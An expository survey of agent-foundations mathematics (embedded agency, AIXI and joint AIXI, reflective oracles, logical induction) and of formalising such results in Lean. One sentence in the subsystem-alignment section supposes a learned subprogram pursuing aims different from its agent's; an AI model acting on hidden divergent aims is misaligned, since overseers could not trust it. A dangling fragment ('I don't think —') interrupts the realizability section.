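# Embedded agency and learning-theoretic alignment: the formal results and how far they can be machine-checked

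## Background: agents inside their world, and what a proof assistant does

Agent foundations is a field of research that seeks a mathematical theory of what makes an algorithm an agent, which kinds of agent are possible, and what each kind can and cannot do. An agent here is any system, including a person, that builds models of its surroundings and uses them to plan towards goals. The field grew out of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people, and its founders wanted theorems about such systems where others had only informal arguments. A minority of those theorems now exist in a form that software called a proof assistant can check line by line.

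The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on the dangers of advanced AI long before the current wave of machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, and that people would also need to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. Understanding why a system would succeed had to wait until such systems existed, but work on understanding the problem could start immediately.

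Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton could not be a mere mechanism, since in chess no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. What Poe lacked was the idea that Claude Shannon described in 1950: lay out the possible continuations as a tree, and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the whole tree. But without it nobody could say what a practical chess program is an approximation *to*, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence was still waiting for its Shannon. (They left program verification out of the agenda, although they called it crucial, because a lively community was already at work on it.)

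A second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), addressed learning systems and the difficulty of giving them the right objective. MIRI later moved towards outreach and policy because it believed too little time remained for the theory. By then the older line of work had a survey, which is still the source of much of its vocabulary.

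### An agent outside its world, and one inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subject through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

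Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller separating her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot carry a complete copy of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and because she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can break or be copied. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, while embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four areas, which they regard as aspects of one problem.

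The problem in *decision theory* is defining what it means for Emmy to pick the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world. Ordinary optimisation takes a function from actions to outcomes and finds the action with the best outcome, but Emmy has no such function.

*Embedded world-models* are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. They have to include the agent itself and be useful to it even though it cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs.

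*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one by continuing to learn. The original agent needs grounds for trusting a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and the successor needs a way to serve goals that the original agent could not fully specify.

*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. Such a conflict can arise unintentionally. An agent that solves problems by searching a rich space of programs may find a program whose aim differs from its own but agreed with it in every case the agent tried.

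A small sum shows how quickly the first of these bites. Suppose that Emmy may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and that she cares about nothing but money. The usual recipe is to compute the expected payoff given each action and to take the action with the larger one. Now suppose that she knows her own program well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. Then P(five) = 0, and for any outcome B,

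P(B | five) = P(B and five) / P(five) = 0/0.

The recipe returns no number for the action Emmy will not take. Making her act at random now and then would give every action a positive probability, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where this would mislead her. Emmy is interviewing to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A theft that comes from a rare random trial might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, while a settled habit of stealing would lose her the job. Her random trials would therefore teach her the wrong thing about what happens when she steals on purpose.

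### Realizability

The second area, world-models, rests on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Work in learning theory often makes this assumption without comment. For a Bayesian agent, which spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and updates on what it sees, realizability means that the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero.

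Some guarantees survive without it. Let π(h) be the agent's initial weight on hypothesis h, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to a sequence of observations e. The agent's own probability for e is the weighted average of all the h(e), so it is at least π(h)·h(e) for every single h. Taking logarithms,

−log P(e) ≤ −log h(e) + log(1/π(h)).

The left side is the agent's total log loss, which penalizes it for assigning low probability to what then happened. However long the agent runs, its loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis h by more than log(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a starting weight of one in a thousand, the difference is at most about ten bits. The derivation doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true.

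But that guarantee only covers prediction relative to the available hypotheses, and it allows some very odd behaviour. For example, an agent might watch a fair coin with only two hypotheses, that heads come up two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first, and each tail halves them. The odds therefore depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which wanders without limit in both directions and keeps returning to zero. The agent will become almost certain of one false hypothesis, then almost certain of the other, and will keep switching forever. Demski and Garrabrant list other failures: probabilities that do not match frequencies, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and mistaken causal structure. Guarantees about *acting* well also require stronger assumptions than guarantees about predicting well. Even for AIXI, the standard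 idealised agent, the known optimality results for actions assume realizability.

Emmy cannot rely on that assumption. A complete description of her world would contain a complete description of her, including the description she is holding, and she cannot store all of that in her own head. Other agents add to the difficulty. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine a mapmaker whose map of an unfinished road will reach the construction crew, who will then build the road so as to prove the map wrong. Every map the mapmaker could draw is therefore false, however large the sheet of paper.

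There is an objection to all this, and Demski and Garrabrant raise it themselves. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, which could be quite a short text, and only be unable to work out what follows from them. In one sense the truth would then be among its hypotheses. I don't think — 

Emmy could object that her picture of the world isn't wrong and that she is only slow to work out what it implies. But Bayes' rule needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, and she cannot compute those probabilities. The objection therefore narrows the claim without removing it. An agent smaller than its world still cannot assume that it holds a hypothesis that is both true and usable.

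### What the learning-theoretic agenda is after

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whose work MIRI has supported, leads the programme that takes this difficulty most directly into learning theory. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, within which one could prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state well-supported conjectures that it is, as cryptographers do about their codes. She wants theorems showing that, whichever hypothesis about the environment is true, the agent's behaviour approaches the best behaviour for that hypothesis at a known rate. Doing well on average over many possible worlds is not enough for her, because people live in only one. The rate matters because an AI system meant to learn human values must be able to do so in a practical amount of time, from the data it will actually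 get. Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that she chose learning theory because she thinks learning, the building of a model of an unknown environment from data, captures most of what matters in thinking, and that recent progress in AI strongly supports this view. Learning theory also already has theorems about what an algorithm can learn and how fast. MIRI's earlier models relied more on logic and provability.

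Such a proof leaves its assumptions open to doubt. Kosoy compares this to a provably secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions doesn't hold. Realizability is one of the assumptions most likely to fail. There is a rich theory of learning without it for plain prediction, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the theory as much less developed for reinforcement learning, where the learner acts and receives rewards. Kosoy's main attempt to fill this gap is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world.

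### A proof assistant from the beginning

A proof on paper leaves small steps to the reader. A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. The one that matters most here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. This is a complete piece of Lean, adapted from the lecture notes of Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*:

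```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_three : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. `Prop` marks `odd n` as a proposition to prove rather than a value to compute. The second line states and names the claim that 3 is odd. The third line proves it by taking k = 1 and then using `by decide`, which runs a small program that confirms 3 = 2·1 + 1 by calculation.

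Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type `Nat`. It checks a proof by checking that the object has the stated type. A small component, the kernel, does only this. The reference version is about 8,000 lines of C++, and there are independent checkers, one of them in Rust, so a bug in one should show up as a disagreement with another. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model produced it, or how unreliable their method was.

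Two features of Lean need checking when someone announces a formal proof. The first is the placeholder `sorry`. If `sorry` replaces the third line above, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and it would accept a false statement such as `odd 4` in the same way. This is useful for laying out a long argument before filling it in. Freer and Subramanian mention a formalisation about the Noperthedron, a solid in which no one can cut a hole large enough for a copy of the solid to pass through. The continuous mathematics is finished, but one `sorry` replaces a computation over about 18.7 million regions.

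The other feature is the axiom. Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on three axioms: equivalent propositions are equal; related elements become equal when one collapses a set along an equivalence relation (which is how one builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers); and one may choose an element from any nonempty type. But an author can declare more axioms, including the hardest lemma needed for the theorem, and the file will still compile without a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms odd_three` lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, and it also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`.

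Most people who formalise mathematics build on an existing library. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a June 2025 workshop where 57 young researchers worked on projects including the prime number theorem, an old result about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. It was formalised partly for the lemmas, which anyone can now reuse. Gaps in Mathlib can add a great deal of work. Freer and Subramanian report that a formalisation of de Finetti's theorem, a classical result on random sequences whose order does not matter, took over 43,000 lines, and that most of the effort went into measure theory the library lacked. This is a concern for formalising agent foundations, which relies heavily on probability and on objects that no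 library has had a reason to include.

AI systems now do a good deal of this writing. Using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical prose into a proof assistant's language is called autoformalisation. In February 2026, a project on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions merged an AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines with no `sorry`. The kernel will reject a badly translated proof, but it can't detect a badly translated definition or statement. Suppose the first line of the example were `n = 2 * k - 1`, which looks like an equally good way to pick out 1, 3, 5 and so on. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so k = 0 gives n = 0, and the kernel will accept a proof that zero is odd.

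### Three things that "mechanise" can mean

The word "mechanise" covers three different tasks, and a result can pass one of them and fail the others.

The first is *checking* a proof. Someone already has the argument and must write it in a form the kernel accepts. This can be long and tedious, and it sometimes turns up mistakes, but everyone knows from the start roughly what the end result should be.

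The second is *finding* a proof of a statement that is already fixed. Freer and Subramanian stress that whether a proof exists in Lean is a separate question from whether anyone can find it. Machines have lately become much better at finding proofs. The Simons Foundation reports that in early 2026 a 23-year-old with ChatGPT and Lean settled Erdős Problem 1196, open for sixty years, in a little over 80 minutes of computing time. A proof can also be found without being machine-checked, as when a language model writes a correct proof in English that nobody ever puts into Lean.

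The third is finding the *definitions and conjectures*. Lean offers almost no help with this, because there is nothing yet for the kernel to accept or reject. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, even though the theorem is dull. Finding definitions and conjectures is a large part of the work in agent foundations. For example, Soares and Fallenstein posed the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. They asked which environments contain a given algorithm, what makes one of those environments simpler than another, and how to score the agent. None of these questions is a statement that anyone could give to a prover. They also doubted that machines could safely take over such work early on. One might ask a capable system for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, they argued, but it would be far harder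 to ask it for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anybody had understood probability.

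## AIXI: an ideal agent that cannot be part of its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, considers every computable possibility, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described it as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI is also the video-game player Alexei written as an equation, so it is useful for seeing exactly where the problems with embedding begin.

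### The mixture

AIXI's way of predicting comes from Ray Solomonoff. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as its program. The chance that a particular program p comes up is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The probability of seeing a sequence x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here, a program consists only of the bits the computer has read by the time it finishes printing x. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight, and the sum excludes programs whose output contradicts the data.

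M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. The difference is the weight M gives to the sequence ending after x. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*.

M is not computable either, because computing it would require knowing which programs will ever print another symbol. A computer can only approximate M(x) from below, by running more programs for longer, and there is no way to know how close the running total is to M(x). Functions that can be approximated in this way are called *lower semicomputable*. Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted sum of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with a positive weight on each. M is therefore always at least a fixed fraction of each one, so the bound on log loss from the previous section holds for M against every computable predictor.

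### The choice of action

At each step t AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Its hypotheses are programs that read actions and print percepts, and that may read only the actions taken so far. The mixture becomes

ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p that answer these actions with these percepts.

With m as the last step, AIXI takes the action a_t that maximises

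Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

The formula works backwards from the end, as Shannon's chess tree does. It finds the best last action for every possible history, averages over what might come before it, finds the best action before that, and so on. Suppose two programs fit the past, a 10-bit one in which only the left button gives a reward of 1 and a 12-bit one in which only the right button does. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when normalized. With two presses to go, starting on the left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because if the first press gives nothing, AIXI learns to press the other button next. Starting on the right has an expected reward of 1.2.

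People disagree about how much this has to do with real AI systems. AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation built around the model, believes that agents trained by reward over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but concedes that the claim needs to be made more rigorous. A reader of its announcement replied that developers use reward to bring out the behaviour they want, whereas the problem AIXI solves does not require reward to convey what that behaviour is.

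### Why it has no place among its own hypotheses

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives AIXI's actions as input from outside, so none can treat those actions as something the world produces. A program may describe a room with a computer in it, and even someone smashing that computer, but it will still read the next action as input.

Rewriting the programs so that they print the actions too would not be enough, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which are all lower semicomputable. To choose an action, AIXI has to compare sums over all of them, and when two sums are very close, approximating them from below cannot show which is larger. Leike and Hutter (2017) show in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that picking the exactly optimal action may take a limiting process run on a machine that can already solve the halting problem.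 A world that contains AIXI, or a second AIXI, is therefore not among the worlds that AIXI considers, so realizability fails. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to address this problem.

### Putting the actions into the mixture

The obvious repair is to write the whole history as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, apply Solomonoff's M to it, and take the probability of each percept given what came before. Researchers generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail until 2025. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) named it joint AIXI and proved some theorems about it.

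Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. A hypothesis that predicted the action gains weight, and so has more influence on the prediction of the next percept. This could be an advantage, for example in a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, where the agent's own choice is evidence about the twin's (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). An agent that assumes its policy and environment are independent can't represent this connection.

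The main negative result uses a very simple environment. Actions and rewards are single bits, there are no observations, and the reward always equals the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards is the product of its probabilities for the individual rewards, so it shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture contains, with a fixed weight, the program that copies each action as the reward, so the probability it gives to the same run stays above a fixed positive number. The joint mixture therefore lacks the property that makes AIXI's mixture a good predictor.

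They repair this with Solomonoff normalisation, which divides the probability of each next symbol by the total over all next symbols, so that they sum to 1. With this change, joint AIXI eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes, as long as the history goes on forever. Since normalising makes the right bit's probability tend to 1, the wrong bit's probability must have been tending to 0 even without it. The probability missing from the right bit in the original failure must therefore have been assigned to the possibility that the sequence would stop.

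The theorem uses actions picked by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter say that the agent's own policy may never produce such a sequence, so none of this shows that joint AIXI would behave badly. The repair is also incomplete. They think it is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, though the question is open, and AIXI Labs still lists how to normalise the universal distribution among its unsolved problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises the more basic problem that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable, so the history it generates with an ordinary environment may still lie outside the hypotheses it considers.

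### Reflective oracles

Game theorists had met the same difficulty before. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

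It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any mixture of their members. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until round t or until somebody defects, and defect from then on. The class of all strategies fails because there are too many for any prior to give each one positive probability. The class of computable strategies fails for the same reason as AIXI: the best response to a mixture of them need not be computable.

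Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015, avoid this problem. An oracle here is an imaginary black box that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "on input x, does machine T output the symbol α with probability above p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the symbols so that the total is 1.

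A reflective oracle can consistently answer a machine's question about its own output, even if the machine then does the opposite, because the oracle can randomize. Suppose T asks whether it outputs α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. A certain yes would be false because T would then output β, and a certain no would be false because T would output α. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes with probability 1/2. T then outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer this question at random.

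A player can now find out what an opponent will do without simulating it, by asking whether a probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a Bayes-optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players using strategies from this class eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do more than slightly better by switching strategies. Bayes-optimal players can explore too little when they don't know the game, so the theorem for unknown games instead uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally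 for that environment for a while, and then draws again. These players end up playing close to best responses even if they begin without knowing that the other players exist.

The reflective class breaks an assumption of one of the earlier theorems that seemed to rule this out. That theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose every move has at least some fixed probability under the randomised strategy. But the reflective class contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine on a list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list therefore eventually makes a move to which this strategy gives probability zero.

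Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein announced a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Two of them also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which acknowledges that the earlier one did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players were Bayesian. Anyone writing the theorem in Lean would have had to specify the kind of player at the start.

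The reflective version of AIXI is also closer to computable than the original. A computer can approach at least one reflective oracle in the limit, although there is no way to tell at any point how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to complete Self-AIXI, a 2023 design for an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. The design had lacked a class of policies that provably contained the agent's own. But the agents still have unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't yet capture Emmy's smallness, and it isn't clear how the agents would represent improving themselves.

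### What a Lean version would need

Proving that AIXI or any other agent eventually does something with probability one requires a probability measure over infinite histories. Lean can construct this measure using the theorem formalised in Marion (2025), *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*. Given a rule that assigns each finite history a probability distribution over what comes next, exactly one distribution over infinite histories agrees with the rule at every finite stage. For an agent, the rule is that the policy picks an action, then the environment returns a percept. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to a similar process, an optimisation algorithm that picks points to query and gets noisy values back.

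The proof is short on paper. Marion's difficulties began with the three dots in the statement, which mean applying the first rule, then the second, and so on. Mathematicians treat (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as the same thing, but in Lean they are different types, and an equation between objects of the two types doesn't make sense. Marion avoided this by replacing the step from one block of time to the next with a rule that takes the whole history up to time a and returns the whole history up to time b, copying the part already known, so that two such rules can be composed without any conversion.

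It was also impossible to prove in Lean that the copied part equals the original with probability one, because on a completely general space the set of exceptions may have no defined probability. This problem would not arise for AIXI, because it has finitely many actions and percepts. An AIXI project could even use the simpler version that Johannes Hölzl had already built in Isabelle, another proof assistant. That version uses the same space at every step, which for AIXI would be the set of action-percept pairs. The theorem requires probabilities that sum to 1, so the leaky environments would first need an extra symbol for "stopped".

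The computability side is newer. Mathlib supplies partial recursive functions, the standard formal notion of a program that may not halt. Milovanov (2026), in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, used them to build a universal machine and the theory of the shortest program that prints a given string. A larger library outside Mathlib, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists Solomonoff induction and "Solomonoff prediction of selected bits" among its contents. The second topic is the subject of a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Wyeth and Hutter took both their failure theorem and their repair from that paper, so much of the groundwork for checking them may already exist. The library's notes also record counterexamples to several claims in published papers.

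General searches found no formalisation of AIXI itself, though they may have missed one in Isabelle or Rocq, since such work is easy to overlook. In a November 2021 discussion on Lean's public forum, Kjos-Hanssen didn't think anyone had formalised Kolmogorov complexity (Kjos-Hanssen and Cilibrasi, 2021), but Lauermann (2021) had done so three months earlier in *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory*.

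Joining the two halves would take care. AIXI's definition requires the probabilities of *whole* sequences to be lower semicomputable. Marion's theorem takes the probabilities of the *next* percept as its input, so it would be natural to define an environment in Lean by those and put the requirement on them instead. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a semimeasure can meet the requirement for whole sequences and fail it for the next symbol. The next symbol's probability is a ratio, and approximating the numerator and denominator from below doesn't approximate the ratio from below. The natural definition would therefore leave out some of AIXI's hypotheses. Lean would accept it without an error, but the theorems proved from it would be about a slightly different agent.

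## Logical induction: beliefs about mathematics that improve with time

AIXI sums over every program as if it had unlimited computing power, whereas Emmy may hold a true hypothesis but lack the time to work out its consequences. The same problem arises in mathematics. Someone who knows how to compute π but hasn't reached the 87,653rd digit will be unsure whether that digit is a 7, and only more calculation can settle the question.

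Probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This requirement is called *logical omniscience*, and Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* lists it among the reasons people give for thinking Bayesian theory too idealised to describe real agents.

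No computer could meet the requirement anyway. If a program could approximate, to any precision, a probability equal to 1 for every provable sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every refutable one, then checking whether a rough approximation was nearer to 1 or to 0 would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. By a classical theorem of logic, no program that always halts can separate them.

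*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner whose probabilities need not be perfectly consistent at any finite time. They can be wrong, and even contradict one another, as long as nobody with limited computing power could make unlimited money by betting against them.

### The criterion

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n, always including the sets from earlier days. The standard example outputs all theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that have a proof of at most n characters. On the same day, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. The reasoner must accept any request to buy or sell shares at its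 stated price. The sequence of prices over all days is called a *market*.

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formula can combine any prices up to and including that day's, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a form of division whose divisor is never less than 1. Every such formula is continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. The trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write down the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

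Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares in every *plausible world*, which is any way of marking all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible, because it can make the same digit of π both even and odd until the deductive process outputs enough to rule that out.

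A trader *exploits* the market if the trader's net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the lower limit as "finite risk tolerance".

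Here is a market that fails. Take a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all its inputs at once. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Suppose that the deductive process outputs φ_n on day n + 10, after running the program, and that on every day n the market prices φ_n at 50 cents. The trader buys one share of φ_n on day n. By day 10 it has spent $5 and the process has confirmed nothing, so in the worst plausible world its net worth is −$5. From then on the process confirms one more share each day, and the worst case on day n is

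(n − 10) × $1 − n × $0.50 = $0.50 × n − $10.

That is −$5 on day 10, zero on day 20 and $40 on day 100. The trader never risks more than $5 and its profits have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

If the confirmations came later and later, this trader would accumulate more and more unsettled shares, and its possible losses would have no limit either. A more patient trader could buy one share and wait for the process to confirm it before buying another. It would never risk more than 50 cents and would gain 50 cents a round, however long the rounds became.

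Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and that a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The obstacle is circularity, since prices must be set to account for trades that depend on those prices. A sentence can even refer to its own price, as in χ, "today this sentence costs less than 50 cents". A trader who bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would win at any price. The rules exclude this trader because orders must be continuous, and this one jumps at 50 cents. A continuous trader that buys at some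 low price and sells at some high one must do neither at some price in between.

The algorithm begins with a single trader. The trader's strategy for the day defines an adjustment that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. (Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, as the paper acknowledges.) Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged, so the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the trader still buys must already be priced at 1, and any sentence the trader still sells must be priced at 0, so neither trade can make money. For example, a trader who buys 0.6 − p shares at price p gets a price of 0.6 and buys nothing, while one who buys a share at any price drives the price to 1.

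The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Each list can be checked because only the finitely many sentences in the trader's strategy matter. The proof that the search ends uses Brouwer's theorem. The daily gains total less than a dollar over all time.

The algorithm must still merge all efficiently computable traders into this one. Some of them could lose any amount, so it first puts each on a budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $8 there. The algorithm shrinks the order to a quarter of its size, so that it can lose only the remaining $2. It then combines the traders into a "trading firm", adding more of them each day and giving later ones rapidly shrinking weights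 so that their combined losses stay finite. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, a fixed fraction of those profits would still be unlimited, and the firm would exploit the market too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit, so no individual trader can exploit them either.

### What the criterion implies

Most of the theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit the lack. For example, if the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution over the ways of completing the theory, and they dominate Solomonoff's M, the mixture over all programs that AIXI uses. Good behaviour in the limit was not new, since an algorithm that Demski published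 in 2012 is also consistent in the limit. Getting the price of every theorem to 1 eventually is also easy, because an algorithm can price everything at 0 and raise each theorem to 1 when its proof is found. The more interesting results are about the prices before a proof is found.

*Provability induction* is the result that if a program can write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, the price of φ_n on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. In the example above, the market would eventually put a high price on φ_n on day n even if confirming it took until day 2ⁿ. This holds because the patient trader would exploit any market whose prices kept dropping well below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

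Some lists have no such pattern. One example is the list of sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for anyone to compute the digit in time. By the theorem on *pseudorandom frequencies*, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10%, provided that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which the frequency of 7s differs from 10%. The digits of π are only conjectured to meet this condition.

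The basic theorem applies only if the overall frequency of truth settles down, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones the reasoner's record looks terrible, and the overall frequency never settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues recover the 50% price with a stronger version of the theorem that tests for patterns only on subsequences sparse enough for each answer to become available before the next question.

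The *self-trust* theorem matters most for robust delegation, the problem of an agent that hands over to a later version of itself. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, then on that supposition it already gives φ a probability of at least about p. Löb's theorem, explained in the next section, prevents an agent that trusts only proofs from having this kind of confidence in its own future proofs. The rough version of the self-trust theorem has a counterexample. Let φ be "on that later day my probability for φ will be below one half". Supposing that the later probability is one half or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a short ramp that rises from 0 to 1, and the theorem then holds.

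### No deadline

All these results hold only in the limit. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that an inductor learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that for every margin of error there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin. N can be arbitrarily large. The patient trader could wait a thousand years between profits of 50 cents, and its total profit would still grow without limit.

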